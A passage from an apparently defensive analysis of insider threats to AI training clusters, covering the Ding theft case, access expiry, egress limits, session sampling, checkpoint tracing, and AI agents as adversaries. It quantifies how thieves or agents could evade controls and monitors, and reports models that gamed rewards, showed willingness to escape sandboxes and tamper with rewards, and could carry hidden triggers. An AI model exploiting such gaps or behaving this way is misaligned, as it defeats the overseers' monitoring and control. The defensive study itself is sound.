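A second person approving his sessions would have seen a real researcher with a real project. Approval of each code change would have been a stronger check, because the approver reads the change before it runs. That depends on whether the harmful change looked harmful and whether research code went through review at all. Reviewing every change would also be a lot of work, because ByteDance's engineers restart jobs to change code or data so often that reviewers might have had to read more than 100 changes a day.

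Narrower access would have stopped him if he interfered with other people's jobs or files. That is possible given his alleged complaint about resources, since researchers who share a cluster often compete for the same GPUs. But if he altered a project he was assigned to, the permissions he needed for his work would also have let him do the damage.

Recording would not have prevented the first change, but it might have shortened the two months. Training jobs often hang for ordinary reasons, so colleagues could have mistaken a deliberate fault for an accident. Once they suspected sabotage, a record of who changed which file would have narrowed the search quickly, provided that the insider used his own account.

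### Ding's uploads from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, including software that helps GPUs work efficiently. His job entitled him to read confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models they supported. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the following sequence of events.

| Date | Event |
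|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account |
| 13 June 2022 | Ding starts receiving emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up |
| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | Ding stays in China, where he meets investors for the start-up |
| 2 May 2023 | The year of uploads ends |
| By 30 May 2023 | Ding has founded his own AI company in China |
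| 2 December 2023 | Ding uploads more files to a second personal account, and Google detects it |
| 8 December 2023 | Ding tells an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 26 December 2023 | Ding resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he has pitched his company to investors, cuts off his access and finds the earlier uploads |

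Ding took technical documents, not model weights. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

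The published totals differ, partly because they count different things. Prosecutors first alleged more than 500 files, and later more than 1,000. At a post-trial hearing, they put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They considered 105 of the documents trade secrets.

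Google discovered Ding's first upload more than 19 months after he made it. He had copied text from the documents into a notes program on his work laptop and uploaded the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google passed its findings to the FBI within days, according to The Wire China. Agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

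In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, when he uploaded the files, knew or intended that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. In his view, the evidence showed only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

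On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Testing the controls on Ding

A broker in front of Google's training nodes would not have stopped Ding, because he copied documents from Google's internal network to his work laptop and did not need a shell on a node. The controls could have helped only if Google had also applied them to its documents, and how well they would have worked there is again a matter of judgement.

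Expiry alone would have changed little, because Ding held the same job throughout and could have renewed his access whenever it ran out. His five months in China are a possible exception. If his access had lapsed while he was away, someone might have asked what he was doing there, though whether that would have mattered depends on whether he was still copying files then. Google already limited the network access of employees who travelled to China.

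Having to give a reason for opening each group of documents might have exposed Ding. At least three of the seven categories of trade secret concerned Google's own chips, while the indictment describes his work mainly in terms of software and GPUs. A single general reason, such as maintaining data centre software, could have covered nearly everything. Ding was also willing to mislead people who asked. He told the investigator that he had uploaded the December files as evidence of his work, but didn't mention the thousand others.

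A second approver would have had many requests to judge, and might have found their range of subjects odd. But in December 2023 another employee helped Ding deceive Google by scanning his badge at a company building on three days when Ding was in China. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* describes this person as an intern. Someone who would do that as a favour might also approve a request for documents, so the company, not the requester, should choose the approver.

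Narrower access might have prevented more of the theft than any other control, but the prosecution and defense disagreed about how widely Google shared the documents. According to the indictment, only employees whose duties related to a subject could see its trade secrets. In that case, Google had already narrowed Ding's access, and the files he stole were mostly ones his job allowed him to read. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued many of the documents were open to a wide range of staff and contractors. If so, tighter limits could have kept much of the material from him. The guilty verdict doesn't settle the disagreement, because a document can be a trade secret even if many employees may read it.

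Google logged employees' file transfers, and both software and human analysts looked for suspicious activity. When investigators searched Ding's history, they found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The logs helped establish what he had done, but nobody had used them in time to stop it.

Google also had a chance to search them three weeks earlier, when it questioned Ding about the December upload. Between that interview and his resignation, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets from his cloud account to his own computer. A company that finds one suspicious session on a training node should therefore review all of that engineer's earlier sessions the same day, before accepting an explanation.

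### One request or fifty

Ding's theft continued for almost 50 weeks, so Google had many chances to notice it. Suppose he had needed approval once a week, and each reviewer had a 5% chance of questioning the request (an invented figure). If the reviews were independent, the chance of at least one reviewer questioning him would have been about 92%. Over nine weeks, roughly the length of the alleged tampering at ByteDance, it would have been 37%, and for a single request, 5%.

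The reviews would not really be independent, because a manager who accepted Ding's explanation in May would probably accept it again in June, and by autumn Ding's requests might have seemed routine. Reviewers would do better if they could see the requester's whole history, since fifty requests that each seem reasonable can add up to a collection of documents that doesn't.

The ByteDance allegations suggest a harder problem, because a saboteur may need only one harmful change, made under an access grant that a colleague was right to approve. A thief who needs only one session to copy a model poses the same problem. Requiring approval more often would have hindered Ding more than it would hinder either of these insiders.

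Tampering discovered late is also easier to undo than theft. A company that finds tampering after two months can discard the affected work and restart from an older checkpoint, though it loses time and computing power. After a theft, it can't make the thief forget a document or be certain it has found every copy. But theft usually involves moving data somewhere it doesn't belong, which monitoring can look for, while tampering can consist entirely of normal actions on the cluster.

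An egress limit designed to protect model weights would probably not have stopped Ding, because 14,000 pages spread over a year would probably fit within RAND's example allowance of one gigabyte a month.

### Whether a record deters insiders

Google's logging didn't deter Ding, but it may have affected how he worked. Prosecutors presented both the PDFs and the badge scans as attempts at concealment, which suggests he took the risk of detection seriously.

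Recording sessions on a training node might deter people more, because it links each command to a named person who has just given a reason for being there. It would probably most deter someone acting out of anger, as ByteDance says its intern did, because such a person gains little from the damage and could lose a career. Someone who plans to leave the country may care less about being identified later than about how soon investigators look.

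Punishment is a weaker deterrent if people expect nobody to notice. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison for Ding (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while his lawyers wanted three months of home confinement (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). He received just under a year, which was much closer to the defence's request but above the recommended range of zero to six months. An engineer considering a similar theft might find that sentence tolerable, but would probably think first about the 19 months in which Google didn't find the uploads.

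People can notice warning signs that logs don't record, and they had done so in almost 40% of cases in the Defense Department study that RAND cites. The employee who scanned Ding's badge knew that he was pretending to be at work, but Google found out from camera footage. A company could make better use of what staff notice by letting them raise concerns privately and having someone check the recent access of the person reported. The 40% figure covers only convicted employees, though, so a company can't use it to estimate how many insiders nobody noticed.

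## How much the cases narrow the window for theft and tampering

Time limits on access do little to stop insiders like Ding and the ByteDance intern, whose jobs required that access. They can do more against outsiders, but how much depends on the details of each system.

| System | What expires | Who approves | Open sessions at expiry | What it records | A route that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
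| Isambard-AI | A 12-hour certificate | Nobody, once a researcher is on a project | Continue | Logins | A new certificate each morning |
| Teleport | A grant of up to 14 days and a separate certificate | Reviewers that the policy names | Continue by default | Terminal output, plus commands and connections if switched on | Slurm jobs |
| AWS just-in-time access | A grant of 1 to 336 hours | Named approvers or an automatic rule | Continue until any session limit | Requests, plus terminal text if switched on | Old permissions that nobody removed |
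| OpenAI's AccessManager | Grants for sensitive resources, of undisclosed length | More than one party, for weight storage | Undisclosed | Undisclosed in detail | The training job's own access to storage |
| Anthropic's two-party control | Permission to reach weights, of undisclosed length | A second employee | Undisclosed for shells, though privileged cloud identities must re-authenticate every hour | Security events, in a central log | Any standing accounts that survived the cuts of 2026 |

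In all three systems with detailed public documentation, a session can by default outlast the permission that opened it, so the real window is often longer than the advertised one.

### Hours of access

The inputs in the following calculations are illustrative unless a source is named. Suppose 200 engineers have standing access to a company's training nodes, so each account is privileged for all 168 hours of the week. The company then switches to just-in-time access, and each engineer takes three four-hour grants a week. Each account is now privileged for 12 of the 168 hours, or 7.1% of the time. On average, about 14 of the 200 accounts are privileged at any moment.

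A thief who copies one engineer's credential at a random moment has a 7.1% chance of getting a live grant. On average, half of the grant's time has already passed, leaving two hours. Averaged over all such thefts, including those that get no live grant, the thief has less than nine minutes of use, compared with months or years for a standing key.

Assuming that theft happens at a random moment understates the risk, though, because malware collects credentials while a laptop is switched on. If engineers take all their grants during a 40-hour working week, a thief who strikes in those hours has a 30% chance of finding an active grant.

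An intruder who stays on the laptop can wait for Priya's next grant. If her grants are spread evenly over the week, the next one starts within 52 hours, and the average wait is about a day. The intruders on Bath's supercomputer in 2020 had about ten days, long enough for four such grants. An intruder who can act as any of the 200 engineers, for example from inside the broker, would hardly have to wait during working hours.

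Reducing the number of grants would delay the intruder more than shortening them. If Priya's three grants each lasted two hours instead of four, the thief's chances would halve, but the intruder's longest wait would grow only from 52 hours to 54. If she needed one four-hour grant a week instead of three, the longest wait would be 164 hours. Better diagnostic tools, which let her repair more faults without a shell, may therefore do more against a patient intruder than shorter grants.

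Sessions that stay open after their grants expire reduce the gain. If one grant in ten leaves a shell open for 12 extra hours, privileged access rises from 2,400 to 3,120 hours a week, or from 7.1% to 9.3% of the original exposure. Teleport has recommended ending sessions after 15 minutes without activity, which would close most forgotten shells but not one in which an intruder keeps typing.

Software accounts can matter even more. If 20 automated accounts also have standing access and the company doesn't change that, they are privileged for a total of 3,360 hours a week, more than all 200 engineers together under the new rules.

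Limiting the scope of each grant could shrink the exposure much further. If each grant covers 16 nodes in a cluster of 2,000, the engineers have 1/1,750 of the combined access to nodes that they had before. That figure is meaningful only if the nodes are separate. If all 2,000 mount the same storage and Priya's account can read the checkpoints there, access to one node is as useful for stealing weights as access to all of them.

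### What companies have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI both announced their 2026 cuts to standing access without giving before-and-after counts. In August 2026, OpenAI described the effect of raising security standards in its research environments as "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The claims about benefits are weaker still. AWS says its just-in-time feature moves customers "closer to zero standing privileges", but that describes the purpose of a product it sells and isn't a measurement. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that AccessManager's controls reduce the risk of unauthorized internal access and compromised accounts, which is reasonable, but it gave no data. A vendor's survey of its own customers wouldn't add much, because companies that buy an access broker often tighten other controls at the same time.

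A company could measure its exposure by adding up the hours each week in which each account, human or automated, can open a shell on a training node. It should test access on the nodes themselves, because a written policy can miss old permissions. Anthropic already runs similar automatic tests, such as checking that two nodes that shouldn't be able to exchange traffic can't. A nightly test could use expired grants to try to log in to a sample of nodes and raise an alarm if any attempt succeeds.

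An independent auditor could verify the total and publish the percentage reduction without naming any account. That figure would measure the reduction in opportunity rather than the number of thefts prevented. Known thefts of frontier model weights are too rare to compare theft rates before and after.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the bandwidth. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so at one gigabit per second the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours.

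| Bandwidth out of the cluster | Time with continuous access | Amount one four-hour grant can move | Grants needed for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 13 minutes | 18 TB | 1 |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours | 1.8 TB | 1 |
| 100 Mb/s | 22 hours | 180 GB | 6 |
| 10 Mb/s | 9.3 days | 18 GB | 56 |

A four-hour limit prevents a thief from making a full copy in one grant only if the bandwidth is below about 0.56 gigabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, the thief needs 56 grants, which would take Priya about 19 weeks at three a week.

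The two limits multiply each other's effect. Over the same slow connection, the copy takes a little over nine days with standing access and 14 times as long with three grants a week, because the account is then privileged for only one fourteenth of the time.

That multiplication fails if the transfer continues between grants. A thief could start a background process, or submit a Slurm job, that keeps sending data after the shell closes. The copy would then take nine days again, and the thief would need only one grant. When a grant ends, the company therefore has to stop everything the session started. It also has to apply the bandwidth limit to jobs as well as people.

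Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so a full copy would take several times longer than in the table. But a thief may not need the full copy. The compression that RAND advises companies to assume would reduce one terabyte to 250 gigabytes, which a thief could copy at 10 megabits per second in 14 grants, or less than five weeks.

A slow connection protects smaller secrets much less. The 18 gigabytes that a thief could copy during one grant could hold a company's entire training code or a complete small model. Part of a large model's weights is less useful, since a model missing many of its layers won't work properly. Interrupting a theft of weights halfway may therefore prevent most of the harm, but a thief of code may have the valuable part after the first minute.

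Blocking outbound traffic to most destinations also helps. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research environment permits outbound traffic only to listed destinations, and in 2026 Anthropic set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. A thief then has to find a permitted destination that accepts uploads, or a flaw in a service that has an outside connection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found such a flaw in the service that supplied software packages. A list of permitted destinations doesn't slow down traffic to them, so the company needs a bandwidth limit too.

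### Adding up the sessions

A slow theft gives the company time to notice, but only if someone adds up what each person sends across sessions. If an alarm goes off only when a single session sends more than 20 gigabytes, a thief who sends 18 gigabytes per session could take the whole model without setting it off.

If the alarm instead goes off when one person sends 50 gigabytes within 30 days, the thief triggers it during the third grant, after taking about 5% of the uncompressed model or 20% of the compressed one. Two or more colluding employees could each stay below 50 gigabytes, so the company also has to track the whole cluster's total traffic.

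A low bandwidth limit makes this kind of monitoring easier because legitimate traffic has to stay low too. Anthropic found that setting preliminary limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. It expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

Reviewing a random sample of sessions works for the same reason. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists sampling rates for monitoring Anthropic's internal AI traffic, including 0.2%, 5% and 25%. If a company reviewed recorded shell sessions at those rates, the odds would be as follows.

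| Share of sessions reviewed | Chance that the sample includes a single tampering session | Chance that it includes at least one of 56 theft sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% | 94% |
| 25% | 25% | Almost 100% |

A 5% sample would very probably include part of a slow theft but would usually miss a single act of sabotage. The figures don't account for whether the reviewer would recognize the problem. Low sampling rates have already been a weakness in practice. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all took place in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The same summary describes a test in which someone from METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

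### What happens after a refusal

Suppose a reviewer refuses a malicious request half the time, and a refusal has no consequence. An attacker who asks three times has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one approval, because the chance of three refusals in a row is one in eight.

Now suppose the first refusal starts an investigation, and the engineer's account can't request access until the investigation ends. The attacker succeeds only if the first request is granted, so the probability falls to 50%.

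| Review of a malicious request | Three attempts, no consequences | Investigation after the first refusal |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who refuses half the time | 87.5% | 50% |
| Two such reviewers, who must both approve | 58% | 25% |
| One reviewer who refuses nine times in ten | 27% | 10% |

The attacker does slightly worse with one reviewer and an investigation of each refusal than with two reviewers and no consequences. Investigating refusals also takes less time than having a second reviewer check every request. The 200 engineers make 600 requests a week. If reviewers refuse 2% of them, mostly because of honest mistakes, a ten-minute phone call about each of the 12 refusals would take two hours a week.

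The call would expose an intruder using Priya's laptop, but if Priya herself were the attacker, she could apologize for naming the wrong node and try again a week later. The company should therefore keep a history of each person's refused requests and show it to whoever reviews their next one.

The company also has to investigate refused requests properly, because it would get little benefit from the rule if it treated every one as a typing error. In a different kind of review, Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use longer than they should have been.

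### Tampering takes seconds

Bandwidth does not slow a saboteur down, because changing one number in a configuration file takes only a few seconds. Cutting a grant from four hours to one still leaves ample time. A saboteur's opportunities depend on the number of grants, and the 200 engineers have 600 a week. Halving the length of every grant leaves that number unchanged, but it falls to 200 if each engineer needs only one grant a week.

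A wrong setting can easily affect training, even by accident. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its runs had trained on the model's written reasoning, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations. It tries hard to avoid such training because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. A saboteur would have a reason to conceal changes like these, unlike the people who made them by mistake.

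A saboteur may not need a shell on a training node either. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments with ordinary flaws, found earlier, that let models earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Anthropic was studying misalignment, not sabotage, but the result suggests that someone who could put flawed environments back into a run could change a model's behaviour without logging in to any node, so approval of shell access would not cover the change.

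For people who need a shell, narrow permissions offer more protection than short-lived ones. Teleport can give a user temporary permission to run one specified command as root and remove the permission when the session closes. In its example, the user can only restart a web server. If a training run hangs, Priya might get permission to run a reviewed script that prints what each process is doing.

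The company has to choose the permitted command carefully, because a debugging tool that can read a running process's memory can usually write to it too. If Priya can run such a tool freely, she can change the weights of the model being trained. The reviewed script should therefore start the tool with fixed options and prevent her from giving it other commands.

### Rebuilding a node

A recording alone can't establish that a node is clean after someone has used it as root. Rebuilding the node removes most of what an intruder could have left on it. A sensible procedure would be:

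1. The scheduler stops sending new work to the node.
2. An administrator copies the logs and, if there is any suspicion, the disk to a separate system.
3. The node erases its disk and installs a fresh system from an image that engineers built and signed elsewhere.
4. The company revokes the node's old keys and issues new ones, because root could have copied them.
5. The node passes a hardware test and returns to the cluster.

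This removes background processes, altered programs, and accounts or keys on the local disk. It doesn't remove a key on shared storage, a job waiting in the queue, a change to the training code or an edited checkpoint. Someone must check those separately. Changes to a component's firmware can also survive, since they aren't on the disk.

Rebuilding may take up only a small share of the cluster's capacity. If each of the 600 weekly grants covers 16 nodes and each rebuild takes half an hour, the cluster loses 4,800 node-hours a week, or 1.4% of the capacity of 2,000 nodes.

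Timing is the harder problem because a large run needs all its nodes at once, so removing one mid-run can stop the others. The company could instead swap the repaired node for a clean spare during the restart that follows most repairs, restart the run from the latest trusted checkpoint, and rebuild the old node afterwards. If the repair didn't require a restart, the rebuild would have to wait for the next one, and the company would have to treat the node as suspect until then.

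After a session without root access, it may be enough to check the node with a program that compares its files with a list of expected fingerprints and looks for leftover processes. The comparison should run from outside the node's operating system where possible, because an intruder who gained root anyway could make the system report false results.

### Linking sessions to checkpoints

If someone discovers tampering weeks later, the company needs to know which checkpoints it can still trust. It can work this out from three sets of records: the broker's list of sessions, the scheduler's list of which job ran on which node, and a list of checkpoints with the time and fingerprint of each. For each session, a program finds the jobs that ran on the same node during or after it and marks every checkpoint those jobs wrote from then on. It also marks any later run that started from a marked checkpoint.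 The marking stops only where the company restarted from an earlier, unmarked checkpoint on clean nodes.

Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every hour, and Priya repairs gpu-0417 without stopping it.

| Time | Event | Can the company rely on the checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The run saves checkpoint A | Yes, as far as Priya's session is concerned |
| 11:10 | Priya opens a shell on gpu-0417 | |
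| 12:00 | The run saves checkpoint B | Only after checking what she did before 12:00 |
| 12:40 | Her session ends | |
| 13:00 | The run saves checkpoint C | Only after checking the whole session |

Checkpoint A is safe only if Priya could not have edited it during her session. So as soon as the run saves the file, the company should store its fingerprint where she can't change it. If the file matches the fingerprint later, nobody has changed it.

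On a long run, almost every checkpoint follows some human access, so a mark means little by itself. It becomes useful once investigators know roughly when the model changed, which they can find out by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A 54-day run with hourly checkpoints would produce 1,296 of them, and 11 tests would narrow the change to one hour. If engineers open 30 four-hour sessions a week on that run, about one session on average would overlap that hour.

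Storing all those checkpoints at one terabyte each would take about 1.3 petabytes. With one checkpoint a day, investigators would need six tests but would have to examine about five sessions.

The method depends on a test that can detect the change. If a saboteur trained the model to misbehave only after a secret phrase, ordinary tests would miss the misbehaviour at every checkpoint. A change that builds up slowly also has no clear starting hour. Investigators would then have to work forwards from suspicious sessions.

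The records must also cover other ways people can change the run, such as restarting it with different code or data, which a list of shell sessions would miss. Each checkpoint should therefore also be labeled with the versions of the code, settings and data that produced it.

A developer that catches a problem quickly can return to an earlier checkpoint without losing much training, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began leaving notes in its code for a reviewer who didn't exist, a sign that it had learned to game its rewards. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the training environments. Nobody had tampered with the run, but the remedy for tampering would be the same. A company that noticed only after two months might have to discard most of a run.

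### The four adversaries compared

The calculations also apply to AI agents, except that an agent with Priya's permissions could try far more changes in one grant than she could. An egress limit slows theft by an agent as much as theft by a person, because data can leave only as fast as the connection allows, but tampering isn't limited in this way. The table compares each adversary's position with what it would be under standing access, assuming that the company closes sessions and stops leftover processes when a grant ends.

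| Adversary | Theft of weights | Tampering with a run |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with only a copied credential | Loses most chances, about 93% at a random moment. A live grant is enough for a full copy if the connection is fast. | Loses the same share of chances, but a few seconds of a live grant are enough. |
| Intruder on an engineer's laptop | Loses little if the connection is fast. With a strict egress limit, needs many grants over several weeks and may be noticed. | Waits about a day for a grant. An approver who phones the engineer can stop a false request but not the misuse of a real one. |
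| Malicious employee | Loses little from expiry or approval. An egress limit and a running total of each person's traffic are the main obstacles. | Loses very little. Narrow permissions reduce the possible damage, and good records help to undo it. |
| AI agent with an employee's permissions | Loses access when the grant ends, but can copy a model within it if the connection is fast. | Loses little, because it works quickly. Narrow permissions of its own are the best protection. |
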